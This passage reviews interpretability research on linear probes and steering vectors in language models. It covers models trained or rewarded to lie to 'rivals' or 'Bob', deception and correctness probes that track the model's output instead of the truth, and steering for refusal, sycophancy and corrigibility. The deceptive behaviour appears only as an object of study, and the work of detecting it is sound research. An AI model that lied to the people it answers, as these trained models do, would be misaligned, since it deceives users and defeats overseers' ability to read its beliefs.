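In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it named "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the answer for Bob was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. They point out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two match on those prompts. When they applied such probes to Bob's prompts, those from middle layers usually tracked the correct answer,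 but those from later layers sometimes tracked the output.

This suggests a remedy that needs no labelled lies. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance, measured on data like its training data, is at least 95% of the best layer's. A related rule, choosing the layer with the best accuracy on ally trials, worked in Jayabahu's version without letters. Throughout the reward training of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe chosen this way classified at least 86% of rival trials correctly, even after the AUROC at the final layer had fallen to zero.

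The usable range of layers can be narrow, though. In the Llama model that learned the game with letters, the ally-only probe reached 1.000 only in layers 10 to 13 of 32 and had fallen to 0.000 by layer 18.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to compare probe scores across prompts or stages of model training. They can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or train one probe and apply it to all of them (freezing). With a frozen probe, the ranking of the same trials can change only if the activations change, while with refitted probes it can also change because refitting found a different direction.

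Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B in the version without letters, keeping the model's weights fixed and varying only the system prompt's instruction about rivals. The instructions ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie every time. The frozen probe was fitted on ally trials under one reference instruction. Under the other 14 instructions, refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

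The gap was largest under one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A researcher with only the refitted probe might have concluded that this instruction made the model hide the truth. The refitted probe may instead have put more weight on the answer in its mixture, and the frozen one more weight on the truth, a difference that can't be detected on ally trials.

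Comparing prompts with similar lying rates doesn't solve the problem, because their refitted scores can still differ widely. The model lied to rivals about 80% of the time under each of two instructions, but the refitted AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080. In 12 pairs of instructions with lying rates within 5 percentage points of each other, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs that had them.

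A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the original game and applied it, without refitting, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. Refitted probes reached 1.000, so the bit was still readable, but not along the old direction. Reporting both frozen and refitted scores shows whether a low frozen score comes from a direction that no longer fits or from information that no linear probe can find.

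### Labels that agree most of the time

Perfect agreement between labels is rare outside controlled games, but partial agreement is common. Many deception probes learn from equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions. For such data, Jayabahu gives the share of examples on which "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied":

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

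In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the supposed lies contained the correct answer. If the model never gave a false answer under the honest instruction, the two labels agreed on roughly 80% to 86% of examples. Researchers can use the remaining examples to test which label a probe follows, if there are enough. If a model obeys the deceptive instruction 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 500 deceptive trials to expect 25 in which it tells the truth.

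Jayabahu ran this test on Gemma-2-9B with five wordings of the instructions. Each probe was trained to detect the deceptive instruction in four wordings, then tested on the fifth to see whether it scored actual lies higher than true answers that disobeyed the instruction. Only two wordings produced enough lies and disobedient truths for the comparison. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one, meaning the probe ranked lies slightly above truths, and 0.080 for the other, meaning it ranked lies far below truths.

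Probes for correct answers have a similar problem, because a model usually judges its correct answers to be correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked them whether their answers were right. The test used only answers that a model had confidently misjudged. Correctness and self-judgement are opposites on these answers, so a probe's AUROCs for the two again sum to one.

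Lu made directions by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, without using the models' judgements. When applied to the other subject, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above correct answers that it had judged wrong. On these answers, the AUROCs were 0.567 to 0.874 for self-judgement, and therefore 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness.

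Separating the labels did not help this time. Lu made a second set of directions by comparing correct and wrong answers within each self-judgement and averaging the two differences. These directions still had AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness on the other subject. The result probably differs from the game's because the game's prompt contains the true bit, while a model may lack information about whether its own answer is right. The test also includes only misjudged answers, so any evidence the model had probably supported the wrong judgement.

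### Where the recovered bit comes from

The bit appears explicitly in the system prompt, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt text carried forward to the last token. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use the opposite rule, so the model needs both the quantities and the rule to determine the bit.

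In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could decode the stated bit by layer 4. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could not decode the inferred bit through layer 16 but decoded it perfectly from layer 24. Separate probes could already decode the two inputs to that bit, which quantity was larger and which rule applied, at layers 8 and 16. Because the inputs were decodable before the bit itself, the bit is unlikely to be a simple copy of the prompt. The ally-only probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested, so choosing an earlier layer would not have helped.

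Training on only one of the two rules made the labels identical again. If the bit is always 1 when the first quantity is larger, "the bit is 1" and "the first quantity is larger" give every example the same label. A probe trained this way scored 1.000 under that rule, but it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when Jayabahu reversed the rule.

The inferred version does not fully reproduce the main result. The instructed Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to teach the inferred game with rewards failed. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. Only a causal test such as steering can show whether the model uses the recovered bit to choose its answer.

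## Using probe directions to change behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by adding a direction found with probes to the activations and measuring whether the answer changes.

### Why reading and steering need separate tests

Adding a probe's weights w to an activation h, at strength α, always raises the probe's own score:

w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α|w|²

Adding αw to the activation, where w is the probe direction, changes the model's answer margin by about α g·w when α is small. Here g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation. Training the probe sets w without using g, because it doesn't involve the layers that turn the activation into an answer.

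A made-up model with two activation dimensions shows that the best linear probe can be a worse steering vector than the plain difference in means. Positive examples average (1, 1) and negative ones (−1, −1). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first dimension and 2 in the second, and the answer depends only on the second, so g = (0, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference in means by the variance, which gives weights proportional to (8, 0.5). It classifies about 98% of examples correctly, relying almost entirely on the first dimension. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, adding the probe's weights moves the margin by 0.06, while adding the difference in means, (2, 2) before scaling, moves it by 0.71.

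Measuring steering with the probe itself hides this problem. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose the steering strength at each layer to push the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and counted reaching that target as success. The success rate was nearly perfect, as expected from the first formula, but it is weak evidence of what the model then wrote.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three tests. Weak decodability means a probe works on new data of the same kind. Strong decodability means the same probe, without retraining, still works after a controlled change to the input. For example, if the target in training was always a red mug, a probe for the target's location may have learned to locate red mugs, and testing with a different target would reveal this. Steerability means moving the activation along the probe direction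 w imitates the effect of changing the input.

Success at probing does not guarantee success at steering, so one test can't replace the other. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could detect failures on medical questions, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct them. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats probing and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

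Steering can also work where a decoding method fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found Function Vectors that steered models towards correct answers even where the logit lens could not find those answers. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer, so it can miss information that a trained probe could find. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of ten such cases.

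*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked best for concepts that the output weights could already pick out of the activations, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This is a reason for caution with multiple-choice questions. The outputs are letters, so a search for directions aligned with the output will tend to find directions that favour a letter.

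### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a five-step method that steers a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each produces a small vector. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced the method to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully.

1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
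2. Train a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation data and keep the top K. The best head in the original experiment reached 83.3%.
4. Choose a direction θ for each of these heads, either the probe's weights or the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers.
5. While the model generates text, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ and α is the strength.

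Multiplying by σ puts the heads on a common scale, so α = 10 moves each head by ten of its own standard deviations.

Steering with the difference in averages worked better than steering with the probe weights. This fits the two-dimensional example, in which the probe gives little weight to a noisy dimension that the model uses. The version based on averages uses the probes only to choose where to steer, and it computes the direction much as CAA does.

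Choosing heads by probe accuracy assumes that a head whose output predicts the property also influences the answer. Gao and colleagues' results include a clear exception.

### ITI on relabelled questions

Gao and colleagues built an ITI-style method for the NormBank questions. They read attention heads' outputs at the last prompt token, at four depths between 50% and 87.5% of the way through the model, and trained a probe on each head to separate the two labels of a contrast. The steering direction was the normalised difference between the two labels' average outputs. They tried 8, 16, 32 or 48 heads at strengths of 5, 10, 15 or 20, and kept the setting with the largest gain on validation questions under the original mapping.

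| Model | Heads | Strength | Validation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 10 | 15.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 10 | 9.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32 | 20 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 5 | not positive |

Llama's best head reached a validation accuracy of 0.785, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels, but steering produced no positive gain. Because the team kept the best setting, no other combination of heads and strength can have had a positive average gain either. The best setting also used the fewest heads and the lowest strength, which suggests that stronger steering made results worse.

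Llama may still use these heads. Their outputs might matter only in combination with those of other heads, or the difference in averages might be the wrong direction for them. But the accuracy of 0.785 did not predict successful steering.

Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any model without a positive gain, so they relabelled the answers only for the three models that had one. The table shows the average effects relative to random directions, in the same log-likelihood units as the main CAA test.

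| A, B, C stand for | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 6.26 | −2.19 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 6.28 | −3.05 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 6.27 | 0.14 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 7.34 | 1.71 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 6.35 | −0.56 |

The extraction-index effect stayed between 6.26 and 7.34 under the new mappings, while the semantic-label effect ranged from −3.05 to +1.71. Under three of the five new mappings, steering moved the models away from the label it was meant to promote.

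Averaging over all six mappings, as for CAA, gives about 6.7 for the part that follows the letter and 0.6 for the part that follows the label. The total of 7.3 is close to the measured 7.54. Letters account for about 92% of the original gain, compared with a little over three quarters for CAA. The two shares come from different sets of models, and A was always in the first row here, so the letter's part again includes any effect of the row. Still, choosing heads with probes did not make steering follow the label more closely.

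The selection procedure may favour heads that track the answer letter rather than its meaning. When C always means "expected", probe accuracy and validation gain can't distinguish a head that tracks the upcoming letter C from one that tracks "expected". Training the probes and choosing the settings on questions that vary which letter means "expected" would remove the advantage that a fixed mapping gives letter-tracking heads on both measures.

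### Steering the position of the correct answer

Researchers sometimes want to control the position of an answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, published in May 2026, studied this in models that write multiple-choice questions. Probes on the question's tokens predicted the position of the correct answer more accurately than guessing or always choosing the most common position, even though the model had not yet written any options. The probes were small neural networks, so the steering experiment needed separate linear directions.

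The researchers took 200 questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had correctly answered A and tried to steer it to answer B. One steering vector was the average activation for B-questions minus the average for A-questions. The other was the weight vector of a logistic regression trained to separate the two groups. They added each vector at either the last or the second-last token of the question, varying the layer and strength.

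The mean difference worked best at the second-last token in layer 13, where it moved 22.2% of the answers from A to B. The last token is usually just a question mark, which may be why vectors from it did worse. The probe weights did best there in the first two layers, with 16–17%. The effect of the mean difference at the second-last token generally grew with strength, while the effect of the probe weights levelled off or fell.

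Random vectors of the same length moved 8–10% of the answers to B, about 40% of the best result of 22.2%. Any disturbance of that size would therefore produce a substantial part of the effect. The comparison used only three random vectors and covered only the mean difference, so there is no random baseline for the probe weights.

Steering also moved answers to the wrong positions, C and D. The paper reports the average of the rates for C and D, so the total share of answers that ended up at either one is twice the reported figure. The table shows both the average and the total for the settings the paper singles out.

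| Token and vector | Layers | A to B | A to C or D, average | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-last, mean difference | 11–14 | up to 16% | 3–6% | 6–12% |
| Last, mean difference | 6 | 16% | 6% | 12% |
| Last, probe weights | early | about 16% | over 10% | over 20% |

In the last row, more answers went to C or D than to B. The probe weights evidently did more to move answers away from A than towards B.

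### When steering changes the question

A shift from A to B can happen in several ways. In one example, the question about "the study of the interactions between organisms and their environment" stayed the same and the model moved "Ecology" from the first option to the second, which was the vector's intended effect.

In other cases, the model wrote a different question. It changed "What is the world's largest desert?", which had the Sahara as option A, to "What is the largest continent?", which had Asia as option B. It also changed a question about how cells become specialised to an ungrammatical one about how they divide, and the answer to the new question was option B.

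In a third kind of case, the steered output was wrong. A question about the heat released when a substance melts kept its wording and all its options, but the model marked B as correct instead of A. After steering, a question about the largest island had four oceans as its options. For the equation cos(q) = 0.5, the model gave the options 90°, 180°, 270° and 360° and marked 180° as the answer. Some steered outputs also contained nonsensical characters at the point of intervention.

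The 22.2% figure includes all of these as successful shifts. The paper gives examples but no frequencies, so the share of questions in which the model kept the content and only moved the answer is unknown. The melting question is especially relevant because the vector affected the letter the model printed after "Answer" but not the order of the options.

The questions may have changed because of how the vectors were made. Answer positions depended heavily on the subject. On a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over the four positions) to 1.5 (every answer in the same position), Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.19 in biology and 1.11 in history with the standard prompt. If questions with the answer at B came from different topics than questions with the answer at A, subtracting their averages would produce a vector that combines position with topic. A probe could also predict the position partly from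 the topic. Computing the differences within each topic would test this.

### Answer probability as a rival explanation

In the answer-position study, the researchers knew that their vectors might contain something besides position. Yu and colleagues argue that the problem is more general. Their hypothesis, published in September 2026, is that directions for correctness, safety and social bias mainly follow the probability the model already assigns to an answer.

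The probability of an answer is not the same as that of a particular piece of text, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that give the same answer its answer basin, and their total probability the basin mass. In symbols, for a question q and an answer a,

m(a) = sum of P(y | q) over all continuations y that give the answer a

Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25 and can continue in four ways (the numbers are made up).

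| Continuation | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "32" | 32 | 0.30 |
| "42" | 42 | 0.28 |
| "The answer is 42" | 42 | 0.24 |
| "17 + 25 = 42" | 42 | 0.18 |

The most probable single continuation is "32", but 42 is the more probable answer, with a total probability of 0.70 against 0.30. The log ratio of these totals is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. In a multiple-choice question, every continuation that begins with A counts as the same answer, so an answer's total probability is the probability of its letter, and the log ratio is the logit margin.

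The hypothesis is that before the model answers, one direction tracks how concentrated the probabilities are, measured by the sum of their squares (0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58 in the example), and that after an answer, another direction tracks that answer's total probability. Under the same hypothesis, adding a vector that points from less probable to more probable answers should make whichever answer was already most probable even more likely.

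Probes in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models moderately supported the first part. Given two new questions, they identified the one with more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time.

### Training where correctness and probability disagree

Correct answers are usually more probable, so a correctness probe could learn either property. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained two probes to predict correctness, one on aligned pairs of answers, where the correct answer was much more probable than the wrong one, and one on conflicting pairs, where the wrong answer was much more probable.

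They then used each probe to pick the best answer to new questions, and compared it with a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average log probability per token. On ARC-Challenge (harder science questions than ARC-Easy), BBQ and SafetyBench, the aligned probe beat the baseline and the conflicting probe fell below it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A probe's performance therefore depends heavily on its training data, as in Jayabahu's game.

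Falling below this baseline doesn't necessarily mean that a probe ranks answers backwards, and the contrast between the aligned and conflicting probes was much weaker on arithmetic. On GSM8K word problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 questions and the conflicting probe for 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions. With Gemma-3-4B, both probes beat the baseline on GSM8K. Neither result looks like a reversal, though 70.7% is hard to judge because picking one of the model's solutions at random might also succeed often.

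In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a probe without using any correct answers. For each of 100 questions, they paired the most probable wrong answer with the least probable wrong answer, and trained the probe to tell which was which. The table shows how often this probe picked the correct answer to new questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
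|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

A probe can do well at picking correct answers without being trained on any labelled correct answers, so a high score on this task does not prove that the probe learned correctness from its labels.

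Some of the probe's advantage over the baseline may come from the probabilities used to train it. Those came from the model's letter choices with all the options shown, while the baseline scored each answer text without showing the alternatives. The model's most probable letter would be a fairer baseline.

All these results could also be explained by a direction that represents the model's own judgement of what is true. When a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, it usually also rates that answer as plausible, and it normally outputs the answer it rates as correct. A direction for "this seems true" would therefore rank wrong answers by probability and fail on conflicting pairs, where the model is mistaken. It would still represent a concept, but that concept would be the model's judgement of truth rather than correctness according to the dataset's answer key.

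When a model has a reason to answer falsely, as in Jayabahu's game, the answer it judges true may not be the one it is most likely to give. The reward-trained Gemma model always lied to rivals, but the mixed probe still recovered the true bit. A linear direction can therefore track the truth even when the model favours a false answer, at least when the prompt states the truth. The ally-only probe inverted the bit, as Yu and colleagues would predict.

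### A vector that favours correct or wrong answers

To steer Gemma-3-4B-PT, Yu and colleagues took activations at the last token of each answer text, subtracted those for wrong answers from those for correct answers, and averaged the differences over 100 BBQ questions or 300 SafetyBench questions. They added each resulting vector at the end of "Answer:" and at the later positions that predict the answer's tokens.

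Half of the test questions were aligned and half were conflicting. On both datasets, the vector helped the correct answer more than the wrong one on aligned questions, but helped the wrong answer more on conflicting ones. A preference for option letters can't explain this reversal, because Yu and colleagues scored complete answer texts.

All the questions used to make the vector were aligned, so "correct minus wrong" was also "more probable minus less probable". As with the ally-only probes, it is therefore not very surprising that the vector failed to follow correctness when correctness and probability were separated.

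Suppose the vector from aligned questions is c + p, where c is a correctness part and p a probability part. The vector from conflicting questions would then be c − p, and the average of the two would be c. Yu and colleagues made vectors from both kinds of question, using 80 pairs for each, and found that the two pointed in nearly opposite directions when plotted in two dimensions. This suggests that p is much larger than c. But the plot's axes were the directions of greatest variation, which tend to be where the two groups differ most, so the plot may exaggerate the contrast. Steering with the average would test whether any correctness part remains, much as Gao and colleagues' mapping-balanced vector did for labels.

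The reversal doesn't mean that the correctness part is zero either. Let m₀ be the correct answer's initial log ratio over the wrong one, and suppose that steering changes it by

change = s + k·m₀

where s follows correctness and k·m₀ follows the initial preference. With s = 0.3 and k = 0.25, a question that starts at m₀ = +2 changes by +0.8, and one that starts at −2 changes by −0.2. The effect reverses even though steering favours correctness by 0.3 in both cases. If the two groups have initial preferences of equal size, the average of their changes gives s. The direction of the effect in each group isn't enough.

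Yu and colleagues also found that questions with a larger gap in probability produced difference vectors that were longer and agreed more closely with each other. When they scaled the resulting steering vectors to the same length, the vectors differed much less in steering strength. This may partly explain Braun's link between agreement and reliable steering, because datasets on which a model has strong preferences would produce both.

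### Ruling out general sharpening

Lowering a model's sampling temperature makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones less probable. It multiplies every log ratio by the same number, which is the formula above with s = 0 and a positive k. In the addition example, multiplying by 1.2 raises the log ratio from 0.85 to 1.02 and the probability of 42 from 70% to 73%. If the model had given 42 a probability of 30%, the same multiplication would lower it to 27%.

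This "sharpening" would help correct answers in the aligned group and wrong answers in the conflicting group. It would also satisfy the steering part of the hypothesis, which only requires that the initially more probable answer gain more. The reported reversal therefore doesn't show whether the vector acts on the probability of particular answers or sharpens the model's output probabilities in general.

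Several additional measurements would help. If the vector only sharpens, then

- it should have no effect on questions where the two answers start out equally probable
- its effect should grow in proportion to the initial log ratio
- it should also make the model more decisive on unrelated text

Yu and colleagues report no comparison with a temperature change or with random directions. Random vectors seem unlikely to produce the reversal, because disturbances often make answer probabilities more equal. A vector built to track how concentrated the answers are would therefore be a harder test. If it produced the same reversal, the contrast between correct and wrong answers would have contributed little.

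### Averaging over option orders

Yu and colleagues obtained many of their probabilities by presenting the options in every order and averaging the letters' logits. Under their simplest model, the logit for an answer is

logit = ln m(a) + effect of the answer's position + a constant for that order

Each answer occupies each position equally often, so the position effects cancel when answers are compared. The remaining term, ln m(a), includes everything about the answer itself that makes the model more or less likely to choose it.

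For example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It gives Sydney 0.5 logits more than Canberra because Sydney is the more familiar name, and it adds 0.7 logits to whichever option comes first. Sydney's margin is then 1.2 when it comes first and −0.2 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.5, which removes the position effect but leaves the preference for Sydney. Yu and colleagues note that averaging also leaves a bias if the effect of position depends on the answer.

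Balancing the order therefore doesn't protect a steering test from the effect they describe. To guard against it, researchers also need to report the steering effect separately for questions where the unsteered model prefers the right answer and those where it prefers a wrong one.

### How much the evidence supports the title

The paper's subtitle is *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, but its probe experiments support a narrower claim that, in the models and tasks tested, answer probability can produce much of a correctness probe's apparent success. The experiments cover four base models from two families, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, plus one smaller instruction-tuned model on arithmetic.

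The evidence on steering is thinner, since it comes from a single 4-billion-parameter base model and two datasets. In both datasets, "correct" is a property of the answer, which makes it easy to confuse with the answer's probability. The experiments don't test directions that concern how the model responds, such as those for a formal tone or a refusal. The steering tests also scored answers that the researchers supplied, so they don't show whether the vector would change the answers the model writes itself.

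## Multiple-choice results compared with open-ended responses

In every multiple-choice test, even one with relabelled options, a model chooses between answers that researchers wrote. People who use a chatbot mostly want it to write its own answers, and a vector that changes the model's choice may not change what it writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They added a CAA vector for corrigibility to Llama 2 7B Chat and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the prompt listed a "Yes" and a "No" answer, but when they deleted the two answers and kept the question, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

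### What free text adds

One reason for such a mismatch is that a margin can change substantially without changing the answer. Suppose steering raises the margin of a refusal over a helpful reply from −4 to −1. That is a large gain in a multiple-choice test, but considering only these two replies, the probability of refusing rises from 2% to 27%, so a model that always picks its most probable reply would still comply. Free-text responses show whether steering changes the preference enough to alter what the model writes, and whether the change lasts beyond the first few words.

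The model can also respond in a way that neither option describes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes reduced stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. A score that compares only a stereotyped answer with its opposite can't detect that suppression.

Panickssery and colleagues turned most of their multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones by deleting the options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. This removes the option letters but adds new confounds. The judge can make mistakes, and a longer reply has more chances to show the behaviour. If steering makes a model repeat cheerful words, a sentiment score based on counting such words will rise. A model that steering has damaged will also make more false statements, which a judge may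 score as hallucination even if the vector has no specific connection to hallucination.

Steering can considerably reduce the quality of a model's output. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths to protect text quality. The review *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an experiment by Cooper Stickland and colleagues in which steering worsened answers to complex questions, in some cases by as much as if the model had been pretrained with half the compute.

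### The same vectors in both tests

Gao and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended tests using the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. For the multiple-choice test, they measured how steering at a strength of +1 changed the log-likelihood margin between the A and B answers. For the open-ended test, each model wrote one reply of up to 100 tokens to every question at strengths of −2, 0 and +2. This produced 918 replies, which implies 153 questions. Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the team used the median score.

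Averaged over the two models, the hallucination vector raised the A/B margin by about 3.3 and the text score by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44). The refusal vector also raised the margin by about 3.3, but the text score changed by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the margin by 0.48 and raised the text score by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75).

The results for each model are less tidy.

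| Behaviour | Model | Change in A/B margin | Change in text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
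| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The two tests give consistent results for hallucination only in the 13B model. (The two text changes for hallucination average 1.5, not the reported 1.60, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) For sycophancy, the A/B margin clearly fell only in the 13B model, and the text score clearly rose only in the 7B model, so the apparent reversal comes from pooling the two models. The two tests still give different results for the 7B model, whose replies became more sycophantic while its A/B answers hardly changed.

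The refusal results are more consistent across the two models. Both models' refusal scores rose on the A/B questions, but neither model clearly refused more in open-ended responses, even though that test used twice the steering strength. Option letters don't explain this difference. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two answers, the effects for hallucination and refusal were 0.94 to 1.10 times the original ones. A vector that only promoted a letter would have had the opposite effect after the swap. So a vector can favour the content of a refusal over that of a helpful answer without making the model refuse in its own words.

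The open-ended test may have had little room to detect an increase in refusals, though. The average refusal effect, as scored by GPT-5.1, was 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which suggests that steering changed the score on hardly any question. This would be good evidence that the vector doesn't cause refusals if the unsteered models had complied with nearly every request, but not if they had already refused nearly every request, because the score could not have risen. The average score before steering would show which was the case.

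### Why only the verdicts are comparable

A margin change of 3.3 and a text-score change of 1.60 are not directly comparable because they are on different scales. The margin compares two supplied answers and has no upper limit, while the text score rates one reply against a written description and has a maximum of 10. The steering strengths also differed, so converting one scale to the other would still not make the comparison fair. Gao and colleagues therefore compare only whether each measure showed an increase, a decrease or no clear change in the behaviour.

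Verdicts also lose information, because "no clear change" can mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the test was too imprecise to detect it. For hallucination in the 7B model, the text interval includes an increase of 1.24 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. For refusal, the intervals exclude increases of half a point or more in both models.

### Checking the judges against people

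To check the model judges, Gao and colleagues had two volunteers score 180 of the 918 replies. The sample covered ten questions for each behaviour, with both models and all three strengths. The volunteers scored the replies in different random orders, without knowing the model, the strength or the automated score. For the 17 replies where their scores differed by three points or more, one of the study's authors decided the score under the same conditions.

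The judges' median score correlated with the final human scores at 0.927, about the same as the correlation between the two volunteers (0.930). The median was within one point of the human score for 81.7% of replies. The judges agreed with one another to within one point on 80% to 86% of replies.

These figures show that the judges could distinguish a very sycophantic reply from an independent one. The experiment depends on a harder task, measuring how steering changes the reply to the same question. Judges could score very well on the first task just because some questions elicit much more sycophancy than others, so it is better to compare the changes in human and automated scores. Across the 12 combinations of model, behaviour and nonzero steering strength, these changes had a correlation of 0.887 and the same sign in 10 cases. That is good agreement for averages over ten questions, but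 the direction of small effects remains uncertain.

Human agreement with the judges also can't reveal a problem with the scoring instructions, because both used the same ones. For hallucination, a score of 10 meant confident fabrication or endorsement of a false premise, so a generally damaged model could get a high score from both. Comparing the replies at −2 and +2, or steering with random vectors of the same length, would test whether general damage explains the high scores.

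### Scoring the likelihood of open responses

A single reply can also hide a steering effect. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards short-term choices and offered it a car now or a better one next year. The prompt ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", so steering appeared to have failed. But short-term continuations were more likely overall. "Immediate" had a probability of 0.39, the same as "latter", and "shorter" and "short" together had 0.16. Without steering, none of these three short-term words was among the ten most likely tokens.

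Pres and colleagues therefore proposed a method that keeps the open question but scores the likelihood of supplied replies.

1. Write a reply that shows the behaviour (positive) and one that shows its opposite (negative) for each question. They used 50 questions per dataset, with replies from GPT-4.
2. Compute the log likelihood of every reply with and without steering, and rescale each set so that the two are comparable.
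3. Select the positive replies that the unsteered model found least likely and the negative ones that it found most likely.
4. Report the average rise for the positive replies and the average fall for the negative ones as separate numbers.

On the most demanding quarter of the replies, ITI for truthfulness raised the likelihood of truthful replies by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by 0.08. CAA for corrigibility lowered the likelihood of corrigible replies by 0.01 and that of the others by 0.04. The vector for short-term choices lowered the likelihood of short-term replies by 0.02 and that of long-term ones by 0.05. An ordinary margin would have shown this last result as a gain of 0.03 towards short-term choices, even though short-term replies had become less likely.

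This method is a compromise between the two kinds of test. The prompt looks like one from real use and contains no options, but the model still doesn't write anything. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 might never produce the replies that GPT-4 wrote.

The likelihood of a whole reply also depends on its length. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found a length-related error in the original evaluation of DoLa, a method that adjusts token scores by contrasting a late layer with an earlier one. That evaluation added up scores that were not proper log probabilities. If each token scores +0.2, a ten-token answer gets 2.0 and a five-token answer gets 1.0, whether or not either is true. With proper probabilities, DoLa's gain for Llama 7B on one measure from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around plausible falsehoods, fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Da Silva and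 colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because OpenAI had withdrawn the model that judged the written version. Such withdrawals make old scores for written answers hard to reproduce.

### Steering summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Because the vectors came from pairs of contrasting texts, such as a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject, the study shows whether steering can work in free text, but not whether success on multiple-choice questions carries over.

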